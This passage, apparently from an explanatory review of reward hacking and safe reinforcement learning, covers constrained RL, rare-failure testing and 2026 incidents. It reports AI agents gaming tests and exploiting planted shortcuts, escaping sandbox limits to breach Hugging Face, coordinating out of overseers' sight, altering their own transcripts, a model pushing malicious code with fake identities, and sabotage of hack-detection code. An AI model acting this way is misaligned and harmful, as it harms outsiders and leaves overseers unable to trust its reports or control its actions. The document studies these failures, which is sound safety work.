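Studies of pressure come closer to the idea of a deadline, but their results are mixed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) found that each step of pressure raised the odds of choosing a shortcut by 40% in written dilemmas. In the paper's experiment on actual cheating, the preregistered effect of pressure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Adding one sentence saying that the specification took priority eliminated cheating in all 280 episodes with that sentence.

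*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents break safety rules when they have too few resources to follow them. It distinguishes this from reward hacking because the objectives and rules in its tests are correct and the agents understand them. An agent that breaks a known rule to finish on time may need a different remedy from one that has found a flaw in its reward.

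A longer step limit wouldn't always be safer. In the off-switch environment, a frozen agent loses a point for every remaining step, so a longer limit strengthens the incentive to disable the switch. Ignoring the button that disables it scores −4 on average with a limit of 50 steps and −29 with 100, while pressing the button scores 38 in either case.

### How the answer depends on score order

The conflicting results mostly make sense once the rewards for the intended behaviour and the shortcut are known.

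| Intended behaviour earns | Likely effect of more exploration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More than the shortcut | Lowers the risk if the agent finds the intended behaviour before lock-in | Absent Supervisor with the supervisor present |
| The same | Can go either way, depending largely on which behaviour was rare | Boat Race; the programming problems in *SimHack* |
| Less than the shortcut | Raises the risk | The off-switch; blocked motorway ramps |

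The common claim that short exploration causes reward hacking is therefore right only for some tasks. When an agent is stuck on a shortcut, the designer should first work out how much reward the intended behaviour would earn, for instance by scoring a few solutions that do the task as intended. If they earn clearly more than the shortcut, it makes sense to run more rollouts or show the agent examples. If they earn the same or less, the designer needs to change the reward or the environment first.

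This check covers only known shortcuts. In the traffic simulation, merging was the best strategy the smaller networks found, so a designer who studied only those networks could have concluded that the proxy favoured the intended behaviour. The larger networks found a strategy that scored higher. More exploration can move a task from the first row of the table to the last by uncovering a shortcut that nobody had considered.

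## Why a high score does not show that an agent is safe

A designer who can't list every shortcut in advance can't rely on the agent's score to detect the dangerous ones, because a successful shortcut raises the score. An unsafe agent can score well for three reasons. The score may leave out the safety condition altogether. It may include the condition but average it with so many ordinary successes that a rare disaster barely changes the result. Or the test may use the same proxy reward as the training, and so repeat any mistake in the proxy.

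These problems need different remedies. Running more test episodes can reveal a rare crash, but not a harm that nobody measures. It also can't expose the looping boat in Boat Race, which would earn +50 in each of a thousand new episodes, just as it did in training.

### Harm that the score leaves out

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the first problem with a cartoon. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the quickest route crosses a lower bridge. In the real world a lion waits on that bridge, but the training simulator has no lion. The agent learns to take the lower bridge and scores better than an expert who knows about the lion and takes a longer route.

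OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot moves to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box in a cluttered space. At every step, the simulator returns a reward for the task and a separate cost, which is normally 1 if the robot is doing something unsafe, such as standing in a hazardous area or touching a moving object, and 0 otherwise. Researchers can use the two numbers to distinguish a robot that does nothing from one that completes the task unsafely, which they cannot do with the single hidden score in DeepMind's gridworlds.

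In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained ordinary agents on the task reward alone, and the agents earned high returns by taking unsafe actions. Their safety violations rose sharply in the versions of the tasks with more hazards.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a larger successor to the suite. They set a limit of 25 cost points per episode and trained agents with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignored the cost. The agents broke the limit in all 26 single-robot tasks, with costs ranging from 1.3 to 38 times the limit. A wheeled robot that had to press buttons accumulated about 400 cost points per episode.

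The results show that being able to sense a hazard isn't enough to make an agent avoid it. But these tasks put hazards in the robot's way by design, so the results don't show how often real rewards leave out a danger.

Return can mislead even when comparing algorithms designed for safety. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), two such algorithms earned better returns than their rivals on Safety-Gymnasium tasks but failed to find a policy within the cost limit. Ranking by return alone would have placed them too high.

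### Rare crashes in a good average

Adding the safety condition to the score doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a fast delivery robot earns 10 points per episode but crashes once in 1,000 episodes, and a crashed episode scores −100. Its average is

$$0.999 \times 10 + 0.001 \times (-100) = 9.89.$$

Suppose a fast robot earns 10 on each run it completes but crashes on one run in 1,000, while a slower robot never crashes and earns 9 per run. The designer may have thought a penalty of 100 per crash was harsh, but the fast robot still has the higher average score, at 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 100 = 9.89. The slower robot would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 990, since 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 990 = 9.

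The result is correct if a 100-point penalty reflects how bad a crash is, as it might for a broken vase. If the crash injures someone, the designer has set the penalty too low, and the average score does not show this.

A short test makes the fast robot look even better. The robot crashes in about one of every 1,000 episodes, so the chance of seeing no crash in 100 episodes is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, which would give the robot a perfect score of 10. Even in 1,000 episodes, the chance of seeing no crash is 37%. The tester needs about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In general, a failure that happens once in $N$ episodes takes about $3N$ episodes to find with that probability.

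A test with no crashes can show only that the crash rate is probably below some limit. After 3,000 episodes without a crash, the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But a fleet that crashed once in 1,000 trips would still have about 1,000 crashes in a million trips.

### How many crashes a driving reward accepts

The fast robot is hypothetical, but published rewards for self-driving cars have the same weakness. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight simple checks for faulty rewards, and one measures how much crashing a reward allows.

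The check compares three trips. In one the car arrives, in another it crashes on the way, and in the last it stays parked. Most people would rank them in that order except that they would put the crash last. The check then looks for the crash probability $p$ at which the reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked:

$$(1-p)\,R_{\text{arrive}} + p\,R_{\text{crash}} = R_{\text{parked}}.$$

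If the probability of a crash is below this threshold, the reward favours driving. The threshold can be converted into kilometres per crash and compared with the figure for human drivers.

Suppose the reward is 10 points per kilometre, the penalty for a crash is 100 points and the trip is 10 kilometres long. Arriving earns 100 points, crashing halfway earns 50 − 100 = −50, and staying parked earns 0. Driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when the probability of a crash, $p$, is 2/3. A car that crashes on two trips out of three covers about 6.7 kilometres per trip on average, so it crashes once every 10 kilometres. Any car that crashes less often than that earns a higher expected reward by driving than by staying parked.

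All the published rewards that the paper could assess in this way allow very frequent crashes. Even under the strictest one, a car would be acceptable if it crashed about 2,000 times as often as the paper estimates that drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do in the United States.

This finding concerns the rewards, and cars trained on them may drive better than the rewards require. All else equal, each reward is still higher when there are fewer crashes. The researchers who wrote the rewards were also working mostly in simulators, where a crash hurts nobody. But a dangerous car could earn a positive average return, so a positive return does not show that a car drives competently.

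A larger crash penalty could correct the reward, but in the example the penalty would have to be about 10 million points, or 100,000 times the reward for a completed trip, to rule out any car that crashes more than once per million kilometres. With a penalty that large, an agent that starts out crashing constantly may learn only to stay parked.

A self-driving car that crashes less often than the average human driver isn't necessarily safe. That average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted, so the car can do better than average and still take risks that a careful driver wouldn't.

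### Setting a limit on harm

Ray and colleagues argue that designers should stop trying to express safety as a penalty. Nobody can work out before training which penalty will produce a given level of safety. If it is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They propose *constrained reinforcement learning*, in which the designer states the acceptable amount of harm directly. The agent should maximise its return $J_r$ among the policies whose average cost $J_c$ stays within a limit $d$:

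$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d.$$

A common way to solve this is the *Lagrangian* method, which turns the limit back into a penalty but lets the training process adjust its size:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each unit of cost. It rises while the policy is over the cost limit, so unsafe behaviour is penalised more heavily, and falls again once the policy is under the limit.

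Suppose the delivery robots' task reward ignores crashes, so that the fast robot earns 10 and the slow one earns 9, and the designer allows one crash per 10,000 episodes. With $\lambda$ at 100, the fast robot loses only 0.1 points per episode to crash penalties and still scores higher than the slow one. But it crashes more often than the designer allows, so training keeps raising $\lambda$, and the designer doesn't have to guess the right value. Once $\lambda$ passes 1,000, the crash penalty exceeds the reward gained from speed and the policy slows down.

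After the policy slows down, $\lambda$ starts to fall, and the policy may speed up again. Ji and colleagues saw the cost swing around the limit in this way in their experiments. A version that also responds to how fast the cost is changing spent less time far above the limit.

Ray and colleagues compared methods on all 18 Safety Gym tasks that include hazards. The table gives return and excess cost over the limit, both relative to ordinary PPO.

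| Method | Return | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, no constraint | 109% | 113% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 78% | 59% |
| TRPO with Lagrangian | 33% | 2% |
| PPO with Lagrangian | 24% | 3% |

A cost figure is informative only alongside the return. The Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the excess cost but gave up most of the return. Some of that loss was necessary for safety, and some was a failure to learn. With the four-legged robot, constrained PPO earned essentially no return, although ordinary PPO had learned to walk. A robot that hardly moves touches few hazards, so its low cost is as weak a sign of safe skill as the good hidden score of the language model that misread the off-switch tile.

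How much reward an agent gives up to be safe also varies by task. When Ji and colleagues gave simulated robots a speed limit, constrained PPO cut the cost (the measure of unsafe behavior) by 98% and lost 45% of the reward. They report that every constrained algorithm kept within the limit on these tasks, but their results include a few exceptions, one at more than twice the limit. In a box-pushing task, however, one constrained method stayed within the limit and earned 5.3 times the return of ordinary PPO, so an unsafe agent doesn't always score higher.

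### Limits that are also averages

The standard constraint has a weakness that the delivery robots have already shown, because $J_c$ is an average. A robot that does nothing unsafe in nine episodes out of ten, but spends 250 steps in a hazard in the tenth, has an average cost of 25 and meets the limit that Ray and colleagues set. The constraint therefore permits those 250 steps, even if they are what the designer fears.

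One alternative is to limit the probability that anything goes wrong. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested this on two Safety Gym tasks. The unconstrained agent had the highest return but low safety. The agent with a limit on the probability of harm had higher return and safety than the agent with a limit on total cost, though the two also used different learning algorithms.

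Another option is to set the cost limit to zero. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, found that several constrained methods rarely reached zero violations even with this limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) also uses a zero limit, and reports both an agent's average cost and the probability that it stays safe. Researchers still test Lagrangian methods on Safety Gym tasks, for example in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026).

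These benchmarks mostly test frequent, minor violations, and the same methods have more trouble with rare disasters. For most of their robots, Ray and colleagues updated the policy after every 30 episodes. If a crash happened once in 1,000 episodes, 97% of those batches would contain none, and the multiplier would fall slightly after each of them. A batch with a crash would then push it up sharply. The adjustments would be right on average but slow and erratic, and the agent would learn only by continuing to crash, though in a simulator those crashes only take up time.

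### Constraints can be wrong too

A constraint protects only against the harm it describes. In the easier goal task in Safety Gym, the room contains a vase, but hitting it does not count as a violation. An agent could satisfy the constraint perfectly and still break the vase in every episode.

Ray and colleagues address the objection that constrained learning only replaces the problem of writing a correct reward with the problem of writing a correct cost. They reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards, and that separating what to do from what to avoid should make this easier. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. They present this as a conjecture, and their experiments don't test it.

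Anwar and colleagues developed a way to learn constraints from demonstrations. Their method searches for places where an agent seeking reward would go but the experts don't, and infers that something there is forbidden. It searches for the smallest set of constraints that explains the experts' behaviour. An agent that had watched experts avoid the lower bridge could learn to avoid it without being told about the lion.

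Inferring constraints from expert demonstrations works only for dangers that the demonstrations reveal. If no rewarding route passes near a hazard, the experts would have no reason to go there anyway, so their absence is not evidence of a constraint. The hazard could still matter when the same robot gets a different task. The experts might also avoid a bridge out of habit, and the agent would then learn a pointless rule.

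Even correct constraints leave the rest of the reward unchanged. Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still hack its reward. The looping boat harms nothing, so limiting collisions would not make it race.

### Searching for rare failures

When failures are too rare for random testing, testers can look for them where they are most likely. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) is an early demonstration of this, using agents that performed well on average. One of them failed about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule given earlier, random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding a failure, which can take more computation than training the agent.

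The method trains a second network to predict which starting situations lead to failure. A good agent provides almost no failures to learn from, so the researchers used weaker versions of the agent, which fail more often, assuming that the strong version has trouble in the same situations.

The tester then samples mostly from the risky situations and adjusts the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose all the failures of the agent above come from 1% of starting situations, and the predictor identifies those situations. Within that 1%, the agent fails once in 1,100 episodes, so about 3,300 episodes are enough to find a failure with 95% probability. Multiplying the failure rate found there by 0.01 gives the rate over all situations. In practice, the tester gives every situation some chance of being sampled, so that failures the predictor misses don't bias the estimate.

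Compared with random testing, the method reduced the amount of testing needed to find failures by a factor of 198 in one simulated setting and 3,100 in the other. The settings were driving a car and controlling a humanoid body. Random testing was also a poor way to choose between agents, since it didn't distinguish 36 of the 50 agents from one another.

Searches of this kind can miss failures that only the strong agent has. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, only networks above a certain size blocked the motorway ramps. A predictor trained on the failures of smaller networks would have had no examples of this behaviour.

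Later researchers have also trained a second agent to make the tested agent fail. In tests of self-driving software, for example, the second agent can learn to behave in traffic in ways that make the car under test collide. This method doesn't require weaker versions of the tested agent, but the second agent may find situations that would almost never arise on a real road, so the method can show that a failure is possible but not how likely it is.

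All these searches need a program that recognises a failure when it occurs. A collision is easy to detect. But if the program misses the same failures that the reward does not penalise, a more efficient search will miss them too and only confirm the high score sooner.

### Tests that share the training proxy

The remaining problem arises when the same score is used to improve an agent's behaviour and to judge it. BAITBENCH, Prasad and colleagues' data-analysis benchmark built around planted shortcuts, reproduces this on a small scale. Its seven language-model agents repeatedly edited a prediction program and scored it on the public test, but never saw the hidden data.

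In one task, the rows describe repeated measurements from the same people or devices. The value to predict is

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise},$$

where $x$ holds the 50 measurements in the row and $b_e$ is a fixed offset for the person or device $e$. An honest model learns the first term. The shortcut is to look up the same person's earlier values and average them, which also captures the offset. This gives an excellent score on the public test, which contains the same people as the training data. The hidden test contains new people, about whom there is nothing to look up.

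Two language-model judges classified an average of 57.1% of runs as reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Five of the seven agents hacked in more than half of their runs. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Among the runs where it recorded some, the rate was 46.8%.

The hacking did not show in the public score. On the tasks with numerical predictions, the typical hacked program had an error about 1.0 higher on hidden data than on the public test, while the gap for other programs was about 0.01. The judges saw the hidden scores, so these figures are not independent confirmation of their verdicts. A third judge, from a model family not used for the agents, gave a similar overall rate, 59.5%.

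The definition behind the 57.1% is broad enough to include programs that exploited the proxy through ordinary optimisation, without any intention to cheat. The basic instructions also didn't say that the program would have to work for new people. In many real projects the users stay the same, and looking up their history is good practice. Some of these runs may therefore reflect a reasonable guess about the task's purpose.

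In the other half of the runs, the instructions warned against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping people or devices, but the rate was still 54.0%, compared with 60.2% without the warning. Most of that small improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 percentage points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

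Prasad and colleagues found that six of the seven agents showed awareness of the exploit in at least 88% of the runs that both judges had called hacking. They conclude that agents frequently submitted exploits they recognised as invalid. An agent counted as aware even if it merely named the shortcut, so this conclusion fits some agents better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned the validity of its method in 34.7% of its hacked runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in only 1.1% and usually presented the shortcut as a successful strategy.

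An agent's notes can sometimes reveal a problem that doesn't show in the score, but a tester can't count on them. Hidden data worked better because the designers knew which shortcut they had planted and could remove it. A hidden test with data from the same people as the public one would have produced a similarly inflated score.

### Whether a better reward would be enough

All these examples involve a flawed measure, so a better reward would partly solve the problem. A reward that subtracted 2,000 points per crash would give the delivery robot an average of 7.99, below the slow robot's 9. If a reward captured everything the designer cares about, with the right weights, the policy with the higher true average would be better by definition.

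Designers must know about a harm beforehand to write a reward that penalises it. Nobody would have thought to penalise cars for parking on a motorway ramp until a trained policy parked them there. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues also gives little reason to expect that a nearly correct reward is automatically safe.

Even with the right reward, a high test score doesn't show that an agent is safe. With the penalty at 2,000, a test of 100 episodes would contain no crash 90% of the time. The fast robot would then score 10 and the slow robot 9, so the fast robot would look better in nine tests out of ten, even though the reward correctly ranks it lower on average.

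Training can make the same mistake. Suppose GRPO trains a policy that behaves like the fast robot half the time and the slow robot the other half, and a group of 16 rollouts contains eight of each. More than 99% of such groups contain no crash, and in those every fast rollout has an advantage of +1 and every slow one has −1. In the rare group with one crash, the crashed rollout gets −3.9. A penalty of 2 million would give the same value, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group. On balance, the updates favour the fast behaviour however large the penalty is.

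A training method that didn't divide by the spread would remove this ceiling, but the agent would then have to learn from rare and enormous penalties. A designer who wants to know whether the agent crashes has to count crashes separately from the score, as Thaman did with exploits. The designer also has to test enough episodes, or choose them well enough, for a crash to appear.

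## When shortcuts cause serious harm

Most of the shortcuts described so far harmed nobody. A simulated boat went back and forth, a robot arm flipped a toy block, and language models copied the answers to test questions. But shortcuts can cause serious harm in three ways. The shortcut itself may be dangerous, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers to improve its score. Learning to take shortcuts may also change how a model behaves on unrelated tasks. And people may rely on work that only appears finished. Dangerous shortcuts led to real incidents in 2026, while most evidence for the other two harms comes from experiments and tests.

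### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

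The agents got around both restrictions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They left messages for one another on an internal server, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, but some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

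METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research sent three researchers to OpenAI to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were going beyond their task. One described the attack as "potentially outside intended scope" but still saw it as a way to reach a solution.

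The investigators and the companies disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted. OpenAI calls reward hacking a "primary driver" and says the agents were trying to look up solutions online. Hugging Face, as quoted by the security company ZeroPath, similarly concluded that from the agent's point of view the whole intrusion was "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". METR's investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours, the agents had found out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to fool it.

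OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. An agent that submitted its improperly obtained flag would have passed without harming any outsider. The agents attacked Hugging Face afterwards, while trying to get past a check that didn't exist, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

Under either explanation, the agents were trying to pass without doing the task, but the difference matters for prevention. Keeping answers off the internet would help against an agent that looks for answers to copy, but would do little about one that already has the answer and is trying to hide where it came from.

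### What OpenAI found in training

The breach happened during an evaluation, where a score doesn't change the model, so it wasn't reward hacking in the training-based sense. OpenAI suspects the models learned the habit earlier. It reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sometimes earned reward for doing so.

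OpenAI's technical report gives two examples. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to set the time shown on a post but could not do so through the interface. It took control of the machine, changed the time and also received a positive reward.

OpenAI says that reinforcing such behaviour "may have contributed" to what happened in July. The explanation is reasonable because the later behaviour was of the same kind, but nobody has retrained the model without those rewards to see whether it would still attack. METR's investigation didn't cover the training runs, so it doesn't confirm the explanation either.

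There is stronger evidence that difficulty played a part. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, because the specified flaw couldn't be used as intended.

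Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. This supports the view that agents find more exploits when they search longer, at least when there is no honest solution. Part of the effect may occur just because agents that work longer have more time to come across other agents' messages.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed an unusual combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. But much of that combination had already appeared in May, when agents in training received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, tried to get around their restrictions and left notes that other agents found. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring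 for ordinary use, but developers also test their most capable models with many of these protections switched off, and the breach occurred during such testing.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

Later that month, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

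In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) were affected. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company considered the behaviour severe.

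AISI attributes the behaviour to the model persistently pursuing a hard task and finding routes that nobody had intended. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks this pushed the agents towards more transgressive methods, but the mistake can't be the full explanation, because the model sometimes behaved the same way when it had the instructions it needed for the intended solution. AISI also hadn't explicitly told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet.

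A shortcut learned in training is only one possible cause here. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the model's reasoning more closely in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

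Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, but when the researchers stopped and asked it, it usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack worked much better, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. Its evidence included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers keep in their projects. In some answers it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers identified 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that let the model carry on, and they call this "motivated reasoning".

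Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion allows the task to continue. Training on results could do this because it also reinforces any convenient false assumption in a successful rollout. But they lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they describe their evidence for this cause as relatively indirect.

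### Whether newer models are safer

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task and analysed the reasons models gave for stopping.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
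| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mostly stopped when an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same disposition might have continued. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, since the output in 89% of its runs described the results shown to it as fabricated.

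Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have better values, or they may behave well because they think they are being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. The looping-boat experiments didn't have this problem, because the boat couldn't recognise a test.

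One objection is that severe cases are extremely rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other internal work. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained access to outside systems without authorisation, all of which the company already knew about, and no others as severe or worse. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

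Four in 481 million is a tiny proportion, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had neither a reason nor an opportunity to attack anyone. In AISI's test, where Mythos 5 had both, it acted improperly in about one run in five. As with the delivery robot's crashes, the average failure rate can be low even when the rate in unusual cases is high.

A search can also miss cases where the model's reasoning makes an attack sound legitimate. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the four incidents, because the model had rationalized its actions as acceptable.

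### From hacking tests to wider misbehaviour

A harmless shortcut could still matter if learning it made a model worse in other ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They taught a model about possible hacks, either through specially written documents or through its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's training that they knew could be hacked.

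The model learned to hack, as expected. It also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming checks, although nobody had rewarded it for this misbehavior. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

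After ordinary safety training with chat-style questions, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Similarly, Mythos 5 condemned the attack when asked about it but continued it during the task, although its training may have produced this gap in a different way.

One surprising remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. This is probably because a model that cheats against its developers' wishes learns that it is a rule-breaker in general, which it doesn't learn when the prompt permits the cheating.

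Inoculation prompting therefore reduces the spread of bad behaviour but doesn't remove the shortcut, so it would offer little protection if the shortcut itself were an attack on somebody's computers. Closing the loophole is better when the developer can do it.

The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation can happen with realistic tasks, but not how often it does. MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model about the hacks and picked vulnerable tasks, so it learned to cheat far more consistently than a developer would normally allow. In OpenAI's incident, nobody had set out to make the model cheat, but the link was narrower, between probing systems in training and attacking systems in an evaluation.

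### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can also spread without further training, because one agent sees what another has done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with a total of 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that it could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

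When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' earlier submissions and whether each was accepted. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated. The main cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty file but not the sentence.

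Once an accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not prevent further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat then cheated too.

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show other agents a method that works. Both seem to contribute. Changing only the label had a large effect, which supports the permission explanation. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But agents that copied cheats labeled "rejected" had probably learned a method, since that label can't act as permission.

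The cheating sometimes carried over to new work within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared, at 39% against 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. The overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents gave no warnings, but reached only 12% when they warned that the test was faulty. The cheating didn't continue on the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

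Warnings worked even better in small teams. One cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat when nobody objected, 12 of 80 after one warning, and 2 of 80 after two. Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been marked as accepted in the file, with 82% of agents still cheating after a warning.

The choice of model mattered too. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that another study found that an earlier one, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks more often than GPT-5.5 did.

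These experiments help explain how the Hugging Face attack could grow to include hundreds of agents. OpenAI says agents there adopted one another's goals, and METR found some that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no obvious reason to do that. But cheating might spread much less where agents can copy an honest solution. In both settings, many or all of the agents faced tasks they couldn't complete honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

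### Work that only appears finished

A shortcut can also do harm when someone trusts its result. If the intermediate files that Thaman's agents invented had contained medical or financial data, someone might have acted on made-up numbers. The documented cases mostly come from tests, so the clearest harm so far is to the tests themselves.

METR's 2025 report on reward hacking found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, where it could see the scoring code, but in fewer than 1% of its attempts at a larger set of software tasks. By mid-2026, METR couldn't confidently judge the real abilities of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it tried to cheat so often, Fortune (2026) reported.

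This matters because developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. A model that finds the answers online may look more capable than it is. NIST uses the term *solution contamination* for cases where an agent solves a task with information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test represents. Discarding every run in which the model cheated could instead make it look less capable than it is, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

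The records that evaluators use to detect cheating may also be unreliable. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents tried to alter the transcripts of their own actions to hide how they had obtained their flags from the scorer. METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different records, but the attempts show why evaluators shouldn't depend on logs that agents can change.

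Estimates of how often current models cheat depend heavily on the test. In July 2026, AISI published a study that counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the scope of its task or did something the rules prohibited. The study's automated monitor could miss cases, so its rates are lower bounds. Every leading model in the study tried to cheat on cybersecurity tasks, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes raised concerns about a prohibited action and then carried it out anyway.

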